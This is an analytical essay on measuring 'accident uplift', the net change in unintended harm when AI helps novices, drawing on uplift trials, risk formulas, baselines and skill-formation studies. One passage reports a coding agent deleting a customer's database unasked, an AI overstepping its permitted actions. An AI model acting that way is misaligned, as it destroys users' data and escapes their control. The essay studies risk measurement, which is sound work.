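# Measuring accident uplift when AI makes inexperienced people more capable and more confident

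## Uplift studies and the accidents they do not count

People use AI systems to do things they never learned to do, such as writing software, choosing a dose of medicine or running a laboratory procedure. Some of them will cause harm by accident, while others will avoid a mistake they would have made on their own. Accident uplift is the net change in unintentional harm when people use AI, compared with a stated baseline without it. It can be positive or negative, and researchers have hardly measured it so far.

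They have put far more work into the related question of whether AI helps people do harm on purpose. Their main tool is the uplift study, an experiment that tests how much access to AI changes what people can do. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people experienced in running such studies. The paper describes how the results increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI models. In a benchmark, the more common kind of test, the AI answers a fixed set of questions alone, so a good score doesn't show what a person could do with the AI's help.

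### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers recruit participants, often novices, meaning people with little or no training in the task, though they may be skilled in other fields. They randomly assign each person to a group that gets an AI system and the internet or to a control group that gets only the internet. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and assessors score the results, ideally without knowing who was in which group.

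Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be more technical or more impatient, and either trait could affect how often they succeed and how often they have accidents. Random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly across the two groups, so a large difference in results suggests that the AI caused it. The control group's internet access also matters, because most people without a chatbot could still search the web. If the control group had no resources at all, the measured effect of AI would include help that a search engine already provides.

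Uplift studies usually summarize their results as a risk ratio, which is the share of the AI group that had some outcome divided by the share of the control group that had it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the outcome was twice as common in the AI group. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often a death or a stroke, but in an uplift study the "risk" is normally the chance of succeeding. Because every experiment has a limited number of participants, researchers also report an interval around the ratio, usually at 95%, which gives roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with AI making no difference, though a wide interval means they are also compatible with many other effect sizes.

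People use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to what bad actors could do. The word also suggests improvement, but some studies find that AI makes people worse at a task, and Paskov and colleagues concede that this makes it a misnomer. It is safer to read uplift as the difference, in either direction, between what people achieve or cause with AI and what the same people do using only what they had before.

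### The Active Site trial

The largest uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. AI models had begun to outscore experts on written biology tests, and the team wanted to know whether the models could also help novices do real laboratory work.

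The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. Participants worked alone on five molecular biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that simulated the work of producing a virus, using low-risk materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find procedures themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

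Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the core sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Outsiders also overestimated success. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The companion forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were 27% with AI and 12% without.

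The more detailed measures, by contrast, favored the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is only suggestive, because the interval includes 1 and the team chose the analysis after seeing the results. When the team split four of the tasks into steps, AI users were more likely to start a task, and they completed 21 of the 22 steps at higher rates. The study tested models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to what novices can do now.

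### What the team counted

All of these figures measure progress towards a goal. Hong and colleagues also recorded how long people took, how many attempts they needed, how hard the work felt and what they typed into the AI. Neither the paper nor its appendices report safety incidents or adverse events for either group, so readers cannot tell whether spills, contaminated benches and near misses (dangerous errors that cause no harm because of luck or a late correction) were common, rare or absent. The omission is a little surprising because the team states that the study meets CONSORT-2025, a reporting standard with roots in medicine, where researchers routinely list the harms in each group of a trial.

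A success rate cannot replace the missing count of accidents. A participant who never begins a task scores zero, and so does one who begins it, splashes a culture across the bench and gives up. A participant who finishes the task but puts the waste in the wrong bin scores a full success. The finding that AI users started more tasks and got further is also ambiguous. Researchers studying misuse would treat it as partial progress towards a dangerous ability. For accident risk, it means that more people reached more points where something can go wrong, but possibly also that more people followed a sound procedure there.

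In the paper's task that required choosing pieces of DNA and reagents, AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups arrived at the correct materials at similar rates. The models often gave wrong answers. A wrong request in this trial mainly wasted time, but acting sooner without choosing better is not obviously a gain when a wrong choice can hurt someone.

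The trial had a different purpose, so it would be unfair to call this a flaw. Active Site also had trained safety officers watching participants throughout, so an incident count would probably have been low and would have reflected the supervision as much as the AI. Still, the officers were already in the room and could have logged incidents. The study cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A second trial on that scale just to count accidents would be hard to fund, whereas adding an incident log to a trial that is already happening would be cheap. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a smaller pilot, argues more broadly for recording how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing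 only whether uplift occurred.

The success rates measure competence, the ability to produce a working result in a task, alone or with AI. Accidents also depend on judgment, the ability to see what could go wrong, notice when it has, and know when to stop or ask an expert. They also depend on confidence, how sure people are that they are right or will succeed, because it affects whether they go ahead. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices got less out of the AI than benchmarks would predict partly because they could not recognise wrong or incomplete answers. That is a lack of judgment, and in their trial it showed up as failed experiments.

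### Why the studies look at malicious people

Uplift studies focus on misuse because a deliberate biological attack could kill a great many people, and AI companies have promised to watch for signs that their models make one easier. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models significantly help individuals deploy weapons of mass destruction. Uplift studies supply the evidence for these assessments. Righetti says in the METR essay that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

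The participants in these studies are ordinary volunteers without malicious intent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists and must make assumptions about which of their characteristics matter. Researchers observe whether the volunteers gain an ability, and malicious intent is added only when someone interprets the result. A careful hobbyist, a careless one, or a person who has never heard that what they are handling is dangerous could gain the same ability.

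These people can cause an accident by getting a single step wrong. Active Site made completion of all three core tasks its main measure because an attacker who fails at one cannot construct the virus. That roughly 94% of participants did not finish the sequence is therefore reassuring about attacks. But those participants spent up to eight weeks handling biological material with incomplete skills, and some of the accident hazards lie in their unfinished attempts.

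Novices are worth studying for accidents because their lack of training is the reason for concern. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the trial, argues that novice uplift is probably the wrong measure of existential risk, since experts would reach dangerous abilities first. That may well be right about deliberate attacks, but it is a weak objection to studying accidents among novices.

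### A definition that nearly covers accidents

Vaccaro and colleagues offer the most developed framework for measuring dangerous uplift. They define harmful capability uplift as "the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm" with an advanced AI model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They propose to express it as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

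A value of 1 means AI adds nothing, and a value of 5 means it multiplies performance by five. If people cannot do the task without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. The framework treats this as a warning of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny.

The framework also adds a third condition, the AI working alone, to the usual two of people working with and without AI. This shows whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the AI's output. Since researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, they have to use safe substitute tasks, and they should check how well performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to be large enough that missing a dangerous effect is unlikely, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

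The paper treats uplift as a matter of deliberate harm. It refers to "determined" users and adversarial objectives, and its conclusion restates the concept as "the change in a person's ability to carry out malicious tasks". The wording of the definition could also include unintended harm, since a person who can now start a fire by mistake has, in a sense, become more able to cause harm. But the formula measures how well people perform a harmful task, and an accident is not a task that people perform well or badly. To count accidents, researchers would have to replace performance with the amount of harm that occurred while people were trying to do something else.

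Much of the design would still work after the replacement. Testing the AI alone would help show which errors come from the AI and which ones people add or catch. The case of the infinite ratio is also relevant, because someone who could not begin a task without AI could not have an accident doing it, so a new capability can bring new accidents with it.

### Has anyone counted accidents?

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks. In most, participants planned attacks, tried to acquire or reconstruct a pathogen on paper, or answered questions about weapons; one was a cybersecurity challenge. The evaluators scored qualities such as accuracy, completeness, viability and speed, and reported ratios from 0.94 to 2.5. None of the nine evaluations measured accidents, as expected for tests of malicious tasks.

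The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees cover more fields, including software engineering, medicine and the social sciences. Fifteen were randomised trials, and seven looked at worst-case misuse. Other trials in this literature measure benefits, such as whether AI makes programmers or customer-service staff more productive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also measures performance, in this case that of novices on computer-based biology tasks. So researchers have tested for intended harm and intended gain, but mostly not for unintended harm.

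None of the nine listed trials, and none found in a keyword search of preprints posted since June 2025, randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI and made unintentional harm the main outcome. The search was narrow and could have missed a trial described in other terms. Three of the 16 studies above will probably never be made public, for security or commercial reasons. The method allows for such a trial. The reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a blank for the human outcome, where researchers could enter an injury or a data leak instead of a test score.

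Some experiments come close to counting accidents, including several on code security that score flaws programmers did not mean to write. The nearest trial in medicine is in *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), who gave 101 American generalist physicians six real consultation cases each and asked for written treatment plans. For two cases the physicians used conventional resources without AI, for two they had a leading chatbot, and for two they could use anything they wanted. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions in these cases by how much good or harm each would do, counting failure to take a needed action as a harm. The researchers then scored the plans, rewarding appropriate actions and weighting errors by severity. Plans written with access to AI scored higher.

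This is evidence that accident uplift can be negative, but the case differs considerably from that of an untrained user. The participants were qualified doctors, the harm was potential harm on paper, and the score mixes safety with general quality of care. Leaving AI out is not necessarily the safe choice, however. Wu and colleagues found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases if a doctor took no action at all, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI models they tested.

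## Accident uplift as a quantity

Without AI, a novice may do a job unaided, hire a professional or leave the job undone, and each choice leads to a different number of accidents. Anyone measuring how many accidents AI adds therefore has to decide what to count and what to compare it with.

### The formula

Risk analysts often measure risk as expected harm, the average amount of harm that an activity would cause over a stated period. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, defines AI risk in these terms. For accidents, expected harm is the product of five terms:

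$$H = N \times a \times e \times m \times h$$

- $N$ is the number of people who attempt the task during the period.
- $a$ is the average number of attempts each person makes.
- $e$ is the chance that an attempt contains a dangerous error, meaning one that could cause harm if nobody corrects it.
- $m$ is the chance that nobody catches the error in time.
- $h$ is the average harm per uncaught error, including the errors that hurt nobody through luck.

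Researchers can measure $h$ in injuries, money or lost records, and $H$ has the same unit. Accident uplift is $H$ with AI minus $H$ without it, or the ratio of the two.

The closest published formula, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), is for deliberate attacks. It multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The paper treats attackers and attempts as separate factors because AI could both tempt more people to attack and let each attacker work faster. Similarly, AI might persuade a novice to rewire a room who would never have dared, and it might let a keen amateur rewire a whole house in the time that one room used to take. A formula for accidents also needs to separate the chance of making an error from the chance of missing it, since a person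 who makes fewer errors with AI may also check less carefully.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use similar arithmetic to compare harm with AI to a baseline. In their main calculation for cyberattacks, AI adds harm by raising the number of attacks and, for some kinds of attack, the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls these effects "volume uplift" and "efficacy uplift". In the accident formula, however, the probabilities are chances of failure. Good advice should lower them even as it draws in more people. Whether accident uplift is positive or negative depends on the sizes of these two effects, so working it out requires data.

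Total harm is the product of the terms, so multiplying the changes in them gives the change in total harm. Suppose AI doubles the number of people attempting a task, and each person makes 1.5 times as many attempts. Suppose also that each attempt is half as likely to contain a dangerous error, but people are 1.5 times as likely to miss such an error. Total harm is then 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times what it was.

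Multiplying averages can mislead when the terms are correlated. Suppose half the users make one attempt each, with a 1% chance of an accident, and the other half make nine each, with a 5% chance per attempt. The averages are five attempts and 3%. Their product is 0.15 accidents per person, but the true figure is 0.23 because the people who try more often are also more likely to have an accident on each attempt. Researchers can avoid this error by applying the formula to each group separately and adding up the results, as Anterola and colleagues do for different kinds of attack.

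A ratio alone can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An absolute difference also stays finite when the baseline is zero. The ratio is still useful for comparing tasks whose harms are measured in different units.

### Per attempt, per person and in total

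In an invented example, 1,000 novices without AI each attempt an electrical repair at home once a year, and 5% have an accident, which makes 50 accidents. With AI, 20,000 novices each attempt it once a year and 1% have an accident, which makes 200. The risk per attempt falls fivefold, but the number of accidents quadruples. Accident uplift is 150 accidents a year, or a ratio of 4.

The 1,000 people who would have tried anyway now have 10 accidents instead of 50, and the 19,000 newcomers have 190. The uplift of 150 is therefore the newcomers' 190 accidents minus the 40 that AI prevented, but the total alone doesn't show this reduction.

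Harm per person can move differently from both the risk per attempt and the total. The same 20,000 attempts could come from 2,500 people who each do eight repairs a year:

| | Without AI | With AI: 20,000 people, one repair each | With AI: 2,500 people, eight repairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per attempt | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents per person | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Total accidents | 50 | 200 | 200 |

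When people do eight repairs each, every repair is five times safer than before, yet the average person has more accidents over the year.

Someone who will do the repair anyway and is deciding whether to consult an AI needs the risk per attempt. An insurer covering that person for a year needs the risk per person, and the local fire service needs the total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that harms such as bad health advice are likely to grow with the number of users, and so argue that a company that weakens its safeguards can add to the total harm even if a competitor has already weakened its own.

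The risk per attempt can also rise while the number of accidents falls. If an AI persuaded 700 of the original 1,000 novices not to attempt their repairs, and the remaining 300 had the hardest repairs, the accident rate might rise from 5% to 8% while accidents fell from 50 to 24.

### The baseline

The figure of 150 is correct only if the 19,000 newcomers would have had no accidents without AI. If 9,000 of them would instead have hired an electrician, and 0.2% of professional repairs lead to an accident, those repairs would have caused 18 accidents. The baseline would then be 68 and the uplift 132.

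| What people would have done without AI | Accidents without AI | Accidents with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried it themselves (1,000) | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Hired an electrician (9,000) | 18 | 90 | +72 |
| Left it undone (10,000) | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Total | 68 | 200 | +132 |

Everyone in the table has a 1% risk with AI. AI therefore cuts the risk to a fifth for people who would have tried the repair alone and multiplies it by five for people who would have hired an electrician.

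The assumed accident rate of zero for undone repairs is questionable, because a faulty socket that nobody fixes can start a fire. Inaction was also often dangerous in Wu and colleagues' medical cases. If more than 1.32% of undone repairs led to an accident, the baseline would exceed 200 and accident uplift would be negative. Few people would think to collect this rate, but a fairly small change in it could reverse the conclusion.

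*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it replaces. This makes sense for an organisation that knows what it did before. The comparison is harder to apply to novices, because AI replaces an electrician for one person, a library book for another and nothing for a third. Researchers could ask people what they would have done without AI, but the answers are not very reliable.

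They also have to decide which AI, if any, the baseline includes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which one they use. The choice can change the sign of the result, so a company could truthfully report either an increase or a decrease in accidents for the same model. If a new model halves the risk of the repair to 0.5% while attempts stay at 20,000, accidents fall to 100. The uplift is then −100 compared with the older model and +32 compared with no AI.

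Comparing each model only with its predecessor also lets small increases accumulate unnoticed. If ten successive releases each raised accidents by 5%, each step would look minor, but together they would raise accidents by 63%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines. For accident uplift, the main baseline should probably be work without AI, with the previous model as a supplement for release decisions. However, the baseline without AI gets harder to observe as fewer people work that way.

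European transport regulators have a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. AI-assisted repair would pass this test if compared with repair by the unaided novice, but fail if compared with repair by the electrician.

### When safer attempts add up to more accidents

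A simple rule gives the point at which growth in attempts cancels an improvement in safety. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the number of attempts without and with AI, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the risk per attempt. If AI divides the risk per attempt by $k = p_0 / p_1$, total accidents rise only when

$$\frac{A_1}{A_0} > k$$

In the original example, $k$ is 5. Accidents would have stayed at 50 if attempts had grown from 1,000 to 5,000, but attempts grew to 20,000 and accidents rose to 200. The rule assumes the other terms stay the same. If newcomers took on more dangerous repairs and each accident did twice as much harm, total harm would exceed its original level once attempts had grown by more than a factor of 2.5.

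The value of $k$ also depends on the baseline. If the comparison includes the electricians, people do 10,000 repairs without AI, at an average risk of 0.68%. With AI, the number of repairs doubles and the average risk rises to 1%, so there is no safety improvement for the extra repairs to offset. A claim that AI makes a task five times safer therefore means little unless we know which group of people it covers.

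Gallbladder surgery is a real case in which the risk per operation fell while the number of operations grew. From 1989, surgeons widely adopted laparoscopic (keyhole) removal of the gallbladder. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) tracked the change with discharge records from all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.84% of operations in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992, so $k$ is 1.5. The yearly rate of operations rose by 28%, from 1.69 to 2.17 per 1,000 residents. Total deaths did not change significantly, which the study attributes to the increase in operations.

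Under the rule, however, a 28% increase in operations is too small to cancel a one-third drop in risk, so deaths should have fallen by about 15%. Deaths from this operation are rare enough that a fall of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Still, the growth in operations would have offset more than half of the safety gain.

The Maryland data also show how $k$ can exaggerate an improvement. Keyhole patients were younger than those who had open surgery and less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder, so some of the fall in deaths per operation may reflect easier cases. The adjusted odds of death were still 78% lower with the keyhole method, which suggests that much of the gain was real. Similarly, if the novices AI attracts mostly have easy jobs to do, the average risk per attempt will fall even if no individual job has become safer. How much AI increases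 attempts has to be measured, and it probably differs a lot between fields.

### Which harms count as accidents

Writers on AI risk often divide it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious. They define accidents as harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings. They argue that this division leaves out structural risk, in which AI causes harm by changing people's incentives and environment, even though nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions.

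The word "accident" in "accident uplift" has its everyday sense, which depends on what the person intended. A chatbot may give correct instructions for stripping paint, and the fumes may still poison a user who follows them in a closed room. Nothing malfunctioned, so the poisoning is not an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, but it adds to accident uplift.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a classification that fits better. It derives six mechanisms from real incidents. The intentional ones are misuse, attacks on AI systems, and systems designed for harm. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because someone deployed it in an unsuitable setting. Accident uplift can involve any of the unintentional mechanisms,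 but not every AI failure is a case of it. For example, Hoffmann describes a faulty algorithm that cut home care for disabled people in Arkansas, which falls outside accident uplift because nobody there was using AI to attempt an unfamiliar job.

In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, far more than to any other mechanism. The count is weak evidence about how often AI failures cause accidents among novices, because the database depends on news reports, and a user's mishap with a chatbot that worked properly would rarely make the news.

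Malfunction and human error tend to occur together. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) classified 8,356 scenarios of things going wrong with AI agents at work. Erroneous action by the agent was the most common and most severe risk, and in 69.5% of those scenarios a person was present and acting on the flawed output. The scenarios are not recorded accidents, but they suggest that blaming only the machine or only the person would often be arbitrary. It is more practical to count every harm the user did not intend and separately record one or more causes for each.

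That rule covers an AI agent that deletes a user's data unasked, as Replit's coding agent did to a customer's database in 2025. Such a case is harder to classify under other schemes. According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment, in which the AI takes actions its programmers didn't intend, from mistakes, in which it causes harm by accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes cases by whether the AI knowingly acted against its developers' intent, which an investigator may be unable to establish. When measuring accident uplift, the deletion counts if the user was using AI and didn't mean to lose the data. People also delete their own files by mistake, and those losses belong in the baseline. The user's behaviour still affects the outcome through $m$, since a confirmation step might have stopped the deletion.

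A user who ignores a warning is a harder case, because they are at fault even though they didn't intend the harm. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk, reads the post as placing negligent harms between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and still blame Boeing. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and recklessness, and treats borderline incidents as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

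Her approach suits accident uplift, partly because the alternative is easy to game. Suppose the AI attaches a warning to every answer, and 150 of the 200 accidents in the repair example happen to people who ignored it. If researchers excluded those 150 as carelessness, 50 accidents would remain, which is below the baseline of 68. AI would appear to prevent accidents even though the warnings hadn't reduced the number of people hurt.

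The formula adds harm to the user and harm to strangers, but most people judge them differently. An amateur who burns their own hand chose the risk, whereas the neighbours in the same building had no say in it. Software may put many more strangers at risk, since one flaw in a popular app can expose everyone who signed up. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of harm separately as well as in total.

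A rare catastrophe and many small losses can also have the same expected harm. If each of the 132 additional accidents costs $500, they cost $66,000 a year. An additional one-in-10,000 annual chance of a $660 million accident has the same expected cost. Few people would be indifferent between the two, and several years of records would almost certainly include the small losses but not the catastrophe.

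Murray and colleagues deal with this by estimating a distribution of outcomes, from which they can calculate, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds a given sum. Aviation has a separate limit for the worst cases. By their account, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Because that limit is a rate, the number of crashes allowed under it grows with the amount of flying.

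Structural causes don't need a separate entry in the count, because they work through the terms of the formula. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. An employer who gives novices AI and then halves their time for checking could raise $m$ in a similar way. An experiment that gave every participant ample time would miss this effect.

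### Weighing accidents against benefits

Critics could object that measuring harm without benefit would count against every useful tool. Ladders, cars and kitchen knives all cause injuries that would not happen without them. A ban on anything with positive accident uplift would favour tools too poor for anyone to want to use.

This is a good argument against such a ban, but not against measuring accidents. It makes sense to report accidents and benefits side by side. In the repair example, the 132 additional accidents come with 10,000 repairs that would not otherwise have happened and 9,000 electricians' bills that people avoided. That is about 1.3 additional accidents per 100 additional repairs. This rate may be acceptable if the typical accident is a blown fuse, but probably not if it is a house fire.

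A count of deaths alone would have hidden a considerable medical advance in gallbladder surgery. Total deaths in Maryland barely changed, but more people had their gallbladders removed. *National Trends in the Adoption of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy over 7 Years* found lower mortality with the keyhole method in every age group. Among patients aged 65 to 79, the average hospital stay was also about five days instead of ten, and the cost was roughly half. Healthier patients may account for part of these differences, and some of the additional operations may have been unnecessary.

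Subtracting the harm from the benefit to get a single figure would require a price for each injury. It would also hide who gains and who loses, since a household may save the electrician's fee while its neighbours bear part of the fire risk. And it would merge groups that need different advice. The 1,000 people who would have done the repair anyway are safer with AI. The 9,000 who would have hired an electrician save money but have 72 more accidents. If those 9,000 all went back to hiring electricians, total accidents would fall from 200 to 128, and the original 1,000 would keep their gain in safety.

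## Competence and judgment

In the repair example, everyone who used AI had the same 1% risk of an accident. Real users' risks will differ, partly because some users understand the work much better than others. With good instructions, a novice may be competent enough to wire a socket as neatly as an electrician, but may still lack the judgment needed to avoid an accident. For example, they may not know that the labels in a fuse box can be wrong, or that a socket that feels warm an hour later needs attention.

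### Three parts of judgment

People can be good at foreseeing hazards without being good at noticing errors or knowing when to stop, so it makes sense to measure the three parts of judgment separately.

Foreseeing a hazard means knowing before the work begins what could go wrong, for example that a wire can be live even though the light switch is off. In the formula for expected harm, this ability mostly lowers $e$, the chance that an attempt contains a dangerous error. Researchers could measure it by asking people to list the dangers of a job in advance and comparing their answers with experts' lists.

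Noticing an error means recognising that something has already gone wrong, perhaps from a smell of hot plastic or a test result that looks too good. Noticing errors lowers $m$, the chance that nobody catches the error in time. Researchers can measure how well people notice errors by planting harmless copies of dangerous ones in a piece of work and counting how many they find.

Novices can avoid some accidents by recognizing when a job is beyond them. An amateur who opens the wall, finds crumbling insulation and calls an electrician makes one fewer risky attempt. A fair test of this judgment would include both jobs that novices can safely finish and jobs they should hand over. If it included only the second kind, a person who gave up on everything would get a perfect score.

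### How practice builds judgment

Without AI, people mostly gain judgment and competence from the same activity. An amateur programmer who wants a working program has to work through a series of failures and find the cause of each one. Those who never learn to do this usually don't finish. A working program is therefore imperfect evidence that its maker knows how such programs fail.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes performance (how well someone does while practising) from learning (what they can still do later and in different conditions). Practice that feels harder often teaches more, because people learn partly by recalling facts, monitoring their own work and correcting errors. If an AI takes over these steps, the user may get better results but learn less.

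A small trial shows how AI can remove the errors that people learn from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned half to work with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and half to work without it. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The median AI user ran into one error, and the median participant without AI ran into three. People without AI also had more errors specific to Trio, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result. To fix those, they had to understand how the package works.

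Some hazards are hard to learn about through practice, though. A programmer will notice if a program doesn't run, but one that exposes customer records to strangers can seem to work perfectly for years. A loose electrical connection may also take years to start a fire. Amateurs can practise for a long time without encountering such dangers, which is one reason trades rely on codes, inspections and apprenticeships. For these hazards, AI doesn't deprive users of a lesson they would have learned from experience, and it may mention a danger they would never have discovered alone. Learning from mistakes can also be dangerous in itself, for example when someone touches a live wire.

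### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting more accidents from this change goes as follows:

1. AI raises what novices can produce.
2. Their own judgment rises less.
3. The AI does not make up the difference.
4. So more of what they produce carries dangers they cannot see.

The second premise can be true even if AI doesn't damage anyone's judgment. For example, it is true of a novice who learns a little about wiring while becoming able to rewire a whole house. All three premises could also be true of one task and false of another, so the argument probably can't be judged for all tasks at once.

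### What novices can produce

There is fairly good evidence that AI makes inexperienced people more capable at tasks that end in a written product. All 26 AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial finished both programming tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

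Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found larger gains among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints, or only books and notes. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with books and notes, and 127% higher with the tutor. The tutor had an advantage because teachers had supplied correct solutions and common mistakes for its instructions.

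Less able workers sometimes gain the most from AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them did 18 tasks that involved inventing a shoe and planning its launch. Graders scored the work of GPT-4 users about 30% to 34% higher than that of colleagues without AI, and the consultants who had done worse on an initial test improved more. All the consultants were highly trained and working in their own field, so this is only indirect evidence about novices.

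*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan small-business owners, some of whom were randomly given a business assistant that ran on GPT-4. On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

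The weaker owners didn't seem to ask worse questions or receive worse advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice each group chose to carry out. This fits the idea that users need judgment to benefit from AI. However, the owners already ran businesses, so they were not beginners. Subgroup results are also less certain than a main result would be.

The first premise would be false for a task if novices with AI produced working results no more often than similar novices without it. Something close to that happened among the weaker Kenyan owners. Active Site's laboratory trial did not settle the question for its hardest sequence of tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the premise is likely to hold more widely now.

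### What they learn while producing it

After the programming tasks, Shen and Tamkin gave everyone a quiz on Trio, which they took without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The difference in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), which were the closest the trial came to measuring whether people notice errors.

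Nobody in the trial had used Trio before, so the AI users probably did learn something. They finished at least as much work as the other group and understood less of it, as the second premise predicts. Their scores also varied a great deal with how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
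| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
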